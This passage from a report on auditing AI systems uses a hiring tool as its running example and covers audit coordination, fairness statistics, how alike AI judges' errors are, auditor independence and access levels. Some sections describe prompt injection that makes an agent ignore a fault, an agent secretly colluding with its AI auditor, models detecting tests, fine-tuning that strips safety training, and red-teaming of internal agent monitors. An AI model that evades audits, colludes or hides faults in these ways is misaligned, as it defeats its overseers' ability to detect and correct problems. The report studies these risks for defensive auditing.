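| Interviewed, as a share of all applications | 27% | 14.7% | 0.54 |

The employer could have calculated the missing factor without the supplier's help, as long as it knew the ratio for the ranking tool, but it would have needed access to the supplier's software to find the cause.

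Under step 6, the owner of the data pipeline sends the finding to everyone whose results relied on the filtered data, and they reopen those results. With separate audits, the matter might end with a note about data quality.

| Earlier finding | Why it is now in doubt | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking tool's impact ratio is 0.84 | The auditor tested nobody with an employment gap | Scores the removed applicants and recalculates the ratio |
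| Employment gaps do not affect scores | Nobody in the data had a gap, so no effect could appear | Adds gaps to a set of CVs and compares the scores and explanations |
| The ranking is stable after retraining | The supplier will have to retrain the model on different data | Repeats the stability tests on several newly trained versions |
| Rejected applicants receive the true reason | The employer told filtered applicants that their scores were too low, but they had no scores | Finds the affected letters and has the employer correct them |
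| The training data represent the people who apply | The supplier removed 30% of group B's records and 10% of group A's | Corrects the documentation and asks a lawyer whether the filter was unlawful |

A filter that removes applicants with employment gaps may amount to indirect discrimination if it harms one group more than others and the employer cannot justify it. The ratio the employer published under New York's law may still be correct, because it is calculated only from applicants who passed the filter.

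The auditors can keep their other findings, such as whether the supplier had a legal right to use the old CVs and whether the parser reads PDF and Word files in the same way, because the filter does not affect them. Without a record of which finding depends on which data, the auditors would have to repeat every check or guess which ones to repeat.

Repairing the filter can also make the tool appear less fair even though the whole process has become fairer. Suppose the supplier switches the filter off, and the existing model passes 30% of the returning applicants from each group. The tool now passes 3,840 people from group A and 768 from group B, or 48% and 38.4% of everyone who applied. The tool's own ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.80, so an auditor who looked only at the model would report that fairness had declined. But the combined ratio for the filter and the tool rises from 0.65 to 0.80.

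If the recruiter's rates stay the same, the ratio for the whole process rises to only 0.67. The opinion would therefore be that the process still fails its criterion, and that the tool and the recruiter both contribute to the remaining gap. It would also list the language model's training data as unexamined.

### Evidence that software can read

Keeping an evidence file by hand is slow, and the documents can be months out of date when an auditor asks for them. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose producing much of the file automatically. They build on OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language), a format that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed for computer security. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, already requires the format.

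They add 16 fields for AI. A compliance officer uses these to write each check in a text file, with the measure, the threshold and what should happen if the model fails: record the failure, warn someone or stop the run. Other fields give the reason for the threshold, the risk that it addresses and any consultation behind it. When an engineer trains or runs the model, the software applies the checks and produces:

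- the result of each check, with the time and the threshold
- a list of open repairs for any failed checks
- a record of which functions the training code used
- hashes of the data and the model, which are short codes that change if the file changes
- an inventory of the software, and details of the hardware and carbon emissions

The researchers tried this on a medical imaging model and on a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 public records. In the credit data, the impact ratio between age groups was 0.286, below the threshold of 0.50, so the software opened a repair item. The researchers reweighted the data to reduce the gap between men and women. After that, the rates for men and women differed by 0.012, and the model's accuracy was 79.5%. The age gap remained because the repair did not address it.

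The credit example also shows why a person still has to read the results, since software that checks the format would accept any of three impact ratios for gender. The paper's results give the ratio as 0.818, which passes the threshold of 0.80. Elsewhere the paper gives it as 0.787, which would fail, and calculates it from "positive" rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. Those percentages match the shares of women and men whom the dataset labels as bad credit risks. Comparing the shares of good risks instead would give a ratio of 0.90.

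Software also cannot justify a threshold. The example requires a ratio of 0.80 for gender but only 0.50 for age, and a person has to defend the difference. The record cites the four-fifths rule as the reason for the gender threshold. That rule is now in legal dispute, so a lawyer would need to review the reason even though the field is complete.

A hash can show that nobody has altered a file, but not that the file contains everything it should. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. The hashes were correct, but they may have been computed from incomplete pages. Similarly, the supplier in the hiring case could produce a correct hash of the filtered CVs. The declaration in step 4 would help because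 the supplier would have to state that it had excluded people with employment gaps.

The proposal also does not cover an organisation's procedures, so an auditor would still have to interview the recruiters and follow complaints. The researchers did not test it on language models. Their first author founded the company that develops the software, but the code is open, so others can check it.

### Who coordinates the work

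The simplest choice is to appoint a lead auditor. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies building the most advanced AI models have an internal chief audit executive, who plans the work, brings in outside specialists and can limit each specialist's access to sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia when one auditing organisation lacks the necessary expertise. A lead auditor can insist on one plan and one evidence file, but has only the powers granted by contract. For example, an auditor hired by the employer could not compel the language model's developer to answer questions.

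A regulator may have that power. For the US government's own AI systems, Caputo proposes audit units within agencies, inspectors general who check whether the units do their job, and a central body that reviews the systems with the greatest impact. The central body could also notice when several agencies have the same problem. Mökander and colleagues expect a government agency to be more uniform and independent than private auditors, but also slower, and other countries might not accept its judgement. The Medical Device Single Audit Program may be a partial answer, since it lets regulators in several countries rely on one audit of a manufacturer. To do the same for hiring tools, regulators would first have to agree on common requirements.

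In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue for a permanent board like those that set accounting standards. They think fixed standards for AI go out of date too quickly, and competing standards make it unclear what an auditor should do. The board would keep revising the standards for audits of systems, governance and applications. It might also accredit auditors or collect their results. A board could specify how suppliers should record the people a filter removes, but under this proposal it would not necessarily coordinate individual audits.

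Manheim and colleagues warn that companies may capture the standards, yet they want a coalition that includes those companies to design the board. They argue that the standards will only work if industry accepts them, and that open procedures and a wide membership can limit industry's influence.

The last option is to leave specialists to work separately and exchange reports. This is cheap, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the figures in different reports are consistent, for example by noticing that 0.84 times 0.83 is about 0.70, not 0.54. An independent intermediary could help. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) describes a proposal by Ben Wagner and co-authors for organisations separate from governments and the audited companies. These organisations would protect personal data and apply consistent methods when a company faces several audits.

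None of these sources compares the arrangements in practice. For the hiring tool, a lead auditor seems the best place to start, because the employer could appoint one without waiting for a new law or institution. The employer's contract with the supplier should require the supplier to share counts from every stage and to reopen findings when the data change. A regulator would still be needed if the supplier or the language model's developer refused to cooperate.

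### Cost, blurred responsibility and audit-washing

Coordination adds meetings, records and repeated tests. Gomez and colleagues rate an audit of several layers as the most expensive type, although shared planning and evidence could offset some of the cost. They also expect its conclusions to stay valid longer than those of a model audit, because controls in one layer can reveal or compensate for a failure in another. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite savings of 40–70% in compliance costs from regulatory software, but the estimate does not come from their own tests.

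A small employer does not need all eight steps at full scale. In the example, multiplying the stage ratios and comparing the result with the overall ratio would have revealed the missing stage. The employer could reserve the more expensive tests for tools that fail this check or affect many people.

Shared work can also blur responsibility. A lead auditor may sign an opinion on tests that they cannot judge. Davis and colleagues warn that in many joint audits the auditor "effectively becomes the auditee", because the people who built the system help to assess it. Naming one owner for each cell and each join makes responsibility clearer. Specialists should also sign their own findings, and the lead auditor should publish any disagreement that step 7 did not resolve. Naming an owner does not help if that person lacks the time or access to do the work, so "unexamined" has to be an acceptable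 answer.

The most serious objection is that a company can use an audit as cover. The German Marshall Fund calls this audit-washing, where an inadequate audit gives false assurance that a company is following laws or norms, and may even excuse the harm it should have prevented. For example, Google submitted a privacy assessment to the US Federal Trade Commission that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services in the same period. The assessor had measured Google against its own goals.

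A critical audit can also fail to change much. In 2020 two civil rights specialists published a report that Facebook had commissioned, and described some of the company's decisions as significant setbacks for civil rights. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. No outside standard defined what counted as failing the audit, and nobody could require the company to act.

A coordinated audit could make this worse, because a single opinion covering three organisations looks more authoritative than a narrow test. But separate audits make it easier to publish only the favourable results, such as the supplier's ratio of 0.84.

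The German Marshall Fund proposes requiring clear answers about who conducted the audit, what they examined, why, and by what method and standards. Manheim and colleagues go further and want auditors to report serious faults even if the company repaired them before release, since unreported repairs hide how often the company's own checks fail. They also want any confidentiality agreement to be public, so that readers know what the auditor may have had to leave out.

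These rules make a misleading audit easier to recognise, but they do not require anyone to repair the system. Before the audit begins, the employer could agree in writing to suspend the tool if the whole process fails its threshold, and give a named manager the power to suspend it.

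## How much several auditors add to one

The lead auditor in the hiring example still has to decide how many other auditors to appoint. Extra auditors can submit more test cases, which makes estimates more precise, and they can notice faults that others missed. They are much less useful for finding faults if they all tend to miss the same ones.

### Sharing test answers

Suppose four auditors test the ranking tool, one each for sex, race, age and disability. The supplier lets each of them submit 500 CVs to estimate the difference in selection rates for their attribute. An applicant whose CV the age auditor submits also has a sex and a race, so the tool's result could help the other auditors without any extra submissions.

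*Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to organise this work. The auditors can work alone, pool their answers after choosing CVs separately, or plan all their queries together. In each case they can see the tool's answers but not its internals.

The precision of an estimate depends on how many answers the auditor has from each group. If the tool selects shares q<sub>A</sub> and q<sub>B</sub> of the two groups, and the auditor has n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> answers, the variance of the estimated difference is

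q<sub>A</sub>(1 − q<sub>A</sub>)/n<sub>A</sub> + q<sub>B</sub>(1 − q<sub>B</sub>)/n<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose the tool selects 50% of group A and 42% of group B. An auditor who works alone and submits 250 CVs from each group has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so an observed gap of 8 points could easily be chance. Pooling adds the 1,500 CVs that the other three auditors chose. If a fifth of those come from group B, the auditor has 1,450 answers for group A and 550 for group B, and the margin falls to about 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish the gap from zero.

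De Vos and colleagues proved that pooling answers afterwards always makes the auditors' estimates more accurate on average if the attributes are unrelated to one another. If the auditors all choose CVs at random, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of auditors, so four auditors halve the typical error.

They also proved that careful sampling matters less as more auditors join. An auditor working alone can gain precision by testing equal numbers from each group. But in a large pool, most of the answers come from other auditors who chose their CVs to test a different attribute, so the result is almost the same as if everyone had sampled at random.

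### Why joint planning can backfire

The third theorem, which is more surprising, concerns auditors who plan together. They might divide applicants into every combination of attributes and test equal numbers from each. If each of m auditors studies one yes-or-no attribute, there are 2<sup>m</sup> combinations: four for two auditors, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. With 500 queries each, five auditors could test about 78 CVs per combination, but ten auditors could test fewer than five CVs in each.

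People are not spread evenly over the combinations. If 70% of applicants are in the majority on each of five unrelated attributes, 17% are in the majority on all five, but that combination would get only 3% of the queries. The variance of the planned estimate is

Σ p<sub>j</sub>² (1/R<sub>j</sub> − 1/(p<sub>j</sub>N)) s<sub>j</sub>²,

where p<sub>j</sub> is the share of the population in combination j, R<sub>j</sub> is the number of queries it gets, s<sub>j</sub>² is the variance of its answers and N is the size of the population. Since p<sub>j</sub> is squared, a large combination with few queries can dominate the total. De Vos and colleagues proved that the variance eventually grows without limit as auditors join, provided that the largest combination always contains at least 1/(2m) of the population. They did not prove that this condition holds in general, but it held for every choice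 of attributes they tried in three datasets.

Those datasets contain 5.9 million US records on health insurance, 1,000 German credit applicants and 6,172 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data. The researchers repeated each simulated audit 300 times. With two auditors, both forms of collaboration reduced the average error by 17.4% to 24.6%. This is close to the theoretical limit, because doubling the number of answers can reduce the typical error by at most 29%. Pooling afterwards kept reducing the error as the number of auditors rose to five. Joint planning with equal samples helped up to four auditors, but adding a fifth either helped very little or increased the error, most clearly in the health insurance data.

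The researchers used the outcomes recorded in each dataset in place of a model's answers, so they did not audit a real model. They also judged joint planning only by the gap for one attribute at a time. Equal samples from every combination of attributes could still help show whether a tool disadvantages, say, older women from group B, but the researchers leave that question for later work.

The estimate applies only to the model that gave the answers, however many the auditors pool. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, point out that a company could later switch to a model that gives the same answers to the audited queries but different answers to others. In their example, if the auditor has tested half of the cases in one group, the company can change the gap between groups by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting any recorded answer. They show how to choose queries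 that limit such changes, but the auditor has to know what type of model the company uses and may need more queries than for a simple estimate.

### Auditors who can share only counts

Data protection law may prevent employers from showing one another their applicants' CVs. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors exchange only four counts: how many people they tested from each group, and how many of those the model selected. The auditors should add the counts together before calculating any rates, because averaging their separate results can be misleading.

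| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 450 of 900 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0 points |
| Auditor 2 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 0 points |
| Both together | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 230 of 1,000 (23%) | 24 points |

In this invented example, neither auditor finds a gap, perhaps because Auditor 2's applicants wanted jobs that were harder to get. The combined gap of 24 points is correct for all the applicants together, but it does not prove that the tool treated anyone unfairly.

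Nobody can check the counts without seeing the CVs, so a dishonest auditor could invent counts to protect the supplier. Biswas and colleagues simulated this with a small open language model that labelled online comments as toxic. Its flagging rate was 23 points higher for comments mentioning Muslims than for those mentioning Christians. Two dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones could bring the estimated gap within the 5-point limit for a fair model.

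One common defence is to use the median of the auditors' results, which gives little weight to unusual reports. But this also discounts honest auditors whose applicants are unusual. Biswas and colleagues instead collect reports in rounds and compare each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same set of cases, so the rates stay fairly steady. A dishonest auditor who keeps adjusting the figures to cancel out everyone else's will be less consistent. A report that differs from the auditor's past reports by S standard deviations gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)², so a difference of four standard deviations reduces its weight to 1/25.

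Biswas and colleagues tested this defence on a second model, which guessed people's occupations from their biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones. Without a defence, an unfair model passed 97% of audits. It passed 24% when the auditors used the median and 3% when they used the new method. The new method's failures all involved a gap of about 6 points, just over the limit. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays consistent can evade a check based on past reports. They also assume that dishonest auditors do not coordinate.

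### The effective number of auditors

Pooling auditors' answers reduces random error, but it does not reveal faults that they all miss for the same reason. If one auditor's software cannot read two-column CVs, a second auditor using the same software will not read them either.

Suppose two auditors miss a fault with probabilities p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, and let r be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

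p<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub> + r√(p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)).

If two auditors each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If the correlation between their misses is 0.44, this rises to about 5%. If the correlation is 1, it rises to 10%, and the second auditor adds nothing.

Ghanem and Al-Bander extend this to larger groups with a formula from survey sampling. Record a 1 when an auditor misses a fault and a 0 otherwise, and let v be the variance of that record. The average over n independent auditors has a variance of v/n. If every pair of auditors has a correlation of r, the variance is instead

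(v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The effective number of auditors is the number of independent ones whose average would have this same variance. Setting v/n<sub>eff</sub> equal to the expression above gives

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, however many auditors the employer hires.

| Auditors hired | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.44 |
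|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.3 |

An employer could estimate r by planting known faults. If two auditors each miss 20 of 200 planted faults, about two of the faults they miss would be the same by chance. If 11 are the same, r is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.5.

The effective number does not determine how often a whole group of auditors will miss a fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two explanations for the same correlation of about 0.44. The auditors may share something, such as a language model, that makes them all miss some faults. Or faults may vary in difficulty, so that auditors with nothing in common still struggle with the same ones.

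| Auditors | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if faults vary in difficulty | All miss, if some faults defeat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 9 | Almost never | 0.9% | 4.6% |

If auditors' misses are correlated because some faults are harder to find than others, more auditors still help. But if there are faults that no auditor can find, adding auditors of the same kind after the second achieves almost nothing. Data from pairs of auditors cannot distinguish these cases, so an employer would need to give the same planted faults to at least three auditors.

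### How alike AI judges' mistakes are

The correlation of 0.44 comes from work on language models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On three sets of 1,000 questions about what can be inferred from short texts, the nine judges' effective number was between 2.2 and 2.5. When they chose the better of two responses, r was 0.44 and the effective number was 2.0.

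On the main set of questions, the majority vote of the nine judges was right 72% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Agreement was also weak evidence of accuracy. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

Choosing models from different families hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as four to six independent ones. That comparison favours people somewhat, because the correct answer was whatever most human annotators chose.

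Li, Yu and Li (2026) enlarged the panel to 32 models in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, but the effective number was still only 1.97 to 2.23. They also measured how the judges' answers departed from the full spread of human opinion, not only whether each answer was right. The panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people by one such measure and 4.2 to 6.5 by another, so the effective number depends on which errors an auditor cares about.

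The choice of judges can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two on each panel with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. The panels became 25% to 56% more diverse by the broadest measure, and slightly more accurate. An employer could do the same with AI auditors, but only if it had test cases with known answers.

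Using stronger models as auditors may not reduce the errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. When one model graded others, it tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

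Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each of 20 employers hiring for the same job picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were necessarily mistakes. But the result shows that applicants may not get a fresh chance with each employer even when employers use different models.

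### Grading an auditor's independence

An auditor can be independent of a company in one respect and not in another. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each of three aspects of independence from 0 to 3. They designed the scale for audits of AI agents and audits by AI agents.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the system | Who could alter the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
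| **0** | The system or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system, because the evidence is its own account |
| **1** | Another team with the same managers | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
| **2** | An outside organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service, with a model and tools from another supplier | Only someone who falsifies a record before it is sealed |
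| **3** | Someone appointed and paid by a third party, with enforceable access | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produced it |

Grades 2 and 3 for evidence depend on tamper-evident records. When the hiring tool rejects an applicant, the software signs a record of the decision and adds it to a log. It regularly calculates a hash of the whole log, and an outside witness keeps a copy of the hash. If someone later deletes the rejection, the log's hash no longer matches the witness's copy. The supplier can still write a false record, so grade 3 also requires the software to run on hardware that can prove which program produced the record.

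The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants a favourable opinion needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 3 for control, but 0 overall if it ran the supplier's own model and relied on the supplier's own account. If a supplier refuses to disclose which model it uses, the auditor cannot get more than 1 for shared components. A named person must sign the final opinion, even if AI agents did most of the work.

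### What the grades predict

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what their model implies for an AI agent that checks invoices. They considered four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that makes the agent ignore a problem, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor. Each percentage below is the chance that the audit finds and reports a fault that the agent missed. The grades are for control, shared components and evidence, in that order.

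| Audit | Grades | Average over four faults | Hardest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Outside firm, different model, tamper-evident logs | 2, 2, 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Internal team, grade 3 components and evidence | 1, 3, 3 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
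| Outside firm, grade 3 components and evidence | 2, 3, 3 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, grade 3 components, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, grade 3 throughout | 3, 3, 3 | 93.0% | 85.9% |

These figures are calculated from inputs the researchers chose, not measured. The inputs include a 10% miss rate, a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, and an assumption that 90% of the misses by an auditor from the same model family have the same cause as the agent's own misses. With these inputs, an internal team using the same model family would report 5.9% of the faults that appear in ordinary logs. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros for audits with ordinary logs follow from the assumption that rewritten logs and secret coordination leave no trace in those logs.

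In the model, an internal team with different components and secure records does much better than an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. This is a reason not to take "external" to mean "independent", but the size of the advantage depends on the chosen values. For example, the grade 3 audits in the table combine models from several suppliers with a simple rule-based program. If that combination were no better than a single different model at finding hidden instructions and secret coordination, the outside firm's 77.3% would fall to 45.8%.

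Ghanem and Al-Bander also have doubts about the weakest-link rule. A grade of 2 for control may not represent the same strength as a grade of 2 for evidence, and the rule cannot account for strength in one aspect making up for weakness in another. In the table, the internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 has a lower overall grade than the outside firm with 2, 2 and 2, but finds more of the hardest faults. The regulator's auditor with ordinary logs also has an overall grade of 1 but finds none of these faults. Multiplying the three grades predicts the worst case slightly better than taking the lowest. Averaging them overstates the protection in 92% of the possible combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade.

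An audit report should therefore give all three grades. The model leaves out false alarms and faults that human auditors find on their own. Nobody has yet tested its predictions by planting faults in real systems.

### AI agents as auditors

AI developers already use AI agents to audit other models. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), Marks and colleagues built agents that search for deception and hidden goals, and these agents helped test Claude Opus 4 before its release. Another tool, Petri, has one model invent scenarios, hold long conversations with the tested model, and simulate the software it uses.

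*ANCHOR* describes how existing auditors of this kind can make a system look safer than it is, because they may refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get the system to do anything harmful. Invented scenarios can also be contrived or inconsistent, which may let the tested model detect the test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) addresses this by starting each test from a record of a real coding session.

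There is little evidence on how accurate AI agents are as auditors. In the medical study by Zhu and colleagues, one of the few in which experts checked an AI auditor's findings, the auditor raised many false alarms but missed few faults. This result may not apply to hiring. It also comes from a single auditor, so it doesn't show how often two would make the same mistake. The studies by Kohli, Li and Kim measured shared mistakes, but on short questions and CV ratings, which are much simpler than auditing a system.

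For the hiring tool, the employer should avoid an AI auditor built on the same language model as the ranking tool, because it may misread the same CVs. Some checks do not need a language model. A short program can count the applicants who enter and leave each stage, and its mistakes are unlikely to resemble the ranking tool's. But it should count from the employer's inbox, because if it read the supplier's filtered file, it would miss the same applicants the ranking tool misses.

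Other checks require judgement, such as whether each rejection letter gives the true reason. For these, the employer can combine AI judges with a random sample of human checks. Suppose AI judges read 7,000 letters and flag 2% as false. People then check 500 of the letters, chosen at random, and find that 25 are false. The judges had flagged ten of those 25 and no others in the sample, so they missed 15 false letters, or 3% of the sample. Adding this 3% to the 2% that the judges flagged overall gives an estimate of 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Without the AI judges, people would have to check about 800 letters to get the same margin of error.

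This kind of estimate can remain sound even if all the judges miss the same faults. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a more advanced version, in which the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. In another test, all the judges failed together on about 8% of the cases. The estimates stayed statistically valid in both tests because they depended on random human checks. Better judges only reduced the number of checks needed. The people checking must sample from all the letters, because a sample of flagged letters cannot contain a fault that every judge missed.

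## Access, payment and the independence of outside auditors

The organisation under audit usually decides what an outside auditor may see, and it often chooses and pays the auditor too. Any of these powers can weaken an audit, however skilled the auditor is. For example, an auditor can take a random sample of an employer's rejection letters only if the employer hands over all of them.

### What each level of access reveals

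*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor may have one kind without another. The table applies the levels to the hiring tool and adds a row for staff.

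| Access | A fault the auditor could find | A fault the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Queries only** | The tool gives equivalent CVs lower scores when they carry names common in group B | The tool rejects anyone whose CV contains a rare phrase that the auditor never tries |
| **Some internals** | The model is almost undecided about applicants whom the product firmly rejects | The same rare phrase, if the probabilities give no hint of it |
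| **Full internals** | The model infers group membership from hobbies and uses it in the score | The supplier deleted CVs with employment gaps before training |
| **Data, code and documents** | The employment-gap filter, or an internal test that the supplier ignored | How the current model treats a new CV, unless the auditor can also run it |
| **Staff** | A manager overruled a tester who wanted to delay the release | Anything that the staff do not know or will not discuss |

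The main weakness of testing by query is that it can miss rare faults. If one CV in 10,000 contains the phrase that triggers a rejection, an auditor who submits 5,000 random CVs has a 61% chance of including none with that phrase (0.9999 to the power of 5,000). Even if the sample included one, the auditor could easily overlook a single odd rejection.

Casper and colleagues add that an auditor who can only query a system cannot study its components separately, so a filter on the model's output may hide what the model itself does. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

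An auditor with the weights can search for faults more efficiently than by guessing at inputs, because a program can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model most strongly towards a bad output. The auditor can also look for evidence that a fault is absent, which queries alone can rarely provide. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Thousands of neutral replies would not prove that it never does so. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to treat the two differently. This evidence is stronger but imperfect, because the classifier may be too simple to detect what the model has stored.

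Further training can expose abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An auditor of the hiring tool might therefore check whether the supplier's own training weakened the language model developer's safeguards.

*Black-Box Access* reviews earlier technical research rather than comparing audits with different access. Some of its examples suggest that query access can be improved. Researchers found several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

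*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should at least be able to query the system. Queries work on any type of model and show how the system actually behaves, whereas a document may be wrong or out of date. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who also consider queries useful, call that claim unsubstantiated.

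When they wrote, outside auditors of the leading commercial models had, as far as was publicly known, received little more than query access and summary documents. Some companies have since gone further. A staff member from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October 2026 METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with someone from the research organisation Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Neither included a comparison team limited to queries, so they do not measure how much the extra access contributed. However, an outsider could hardly have tested an internal monitoring system without the company giving them access.

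Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later in 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models improve faster, everyone has less time to find the dangers in each one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access the company began giving METR as "employee-like".

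METR's team spent eleven weeks on the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, staffing figures, data on training compute, and performance data for released and unreleased models. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

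METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate, from a combined index of benchmarks, was a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It was more confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

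METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

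That table shows readers how much they are taking on trust, but it does not let them check METR's reasoning. This is a serious limit because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same material. Redactions are not always so important. In the earlier exercise with four companies, METR reported that the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

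METR's access to Anthropic's private risk report revealed details that querying could not have. The public version, published in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

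METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Anthropic says it withholds some information from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Malicious use is less of a concern with a hiring tool, but a supplier may still fear that an auditor will pass its methods to a rival, and applicants have an interest in keeping their CVs private.

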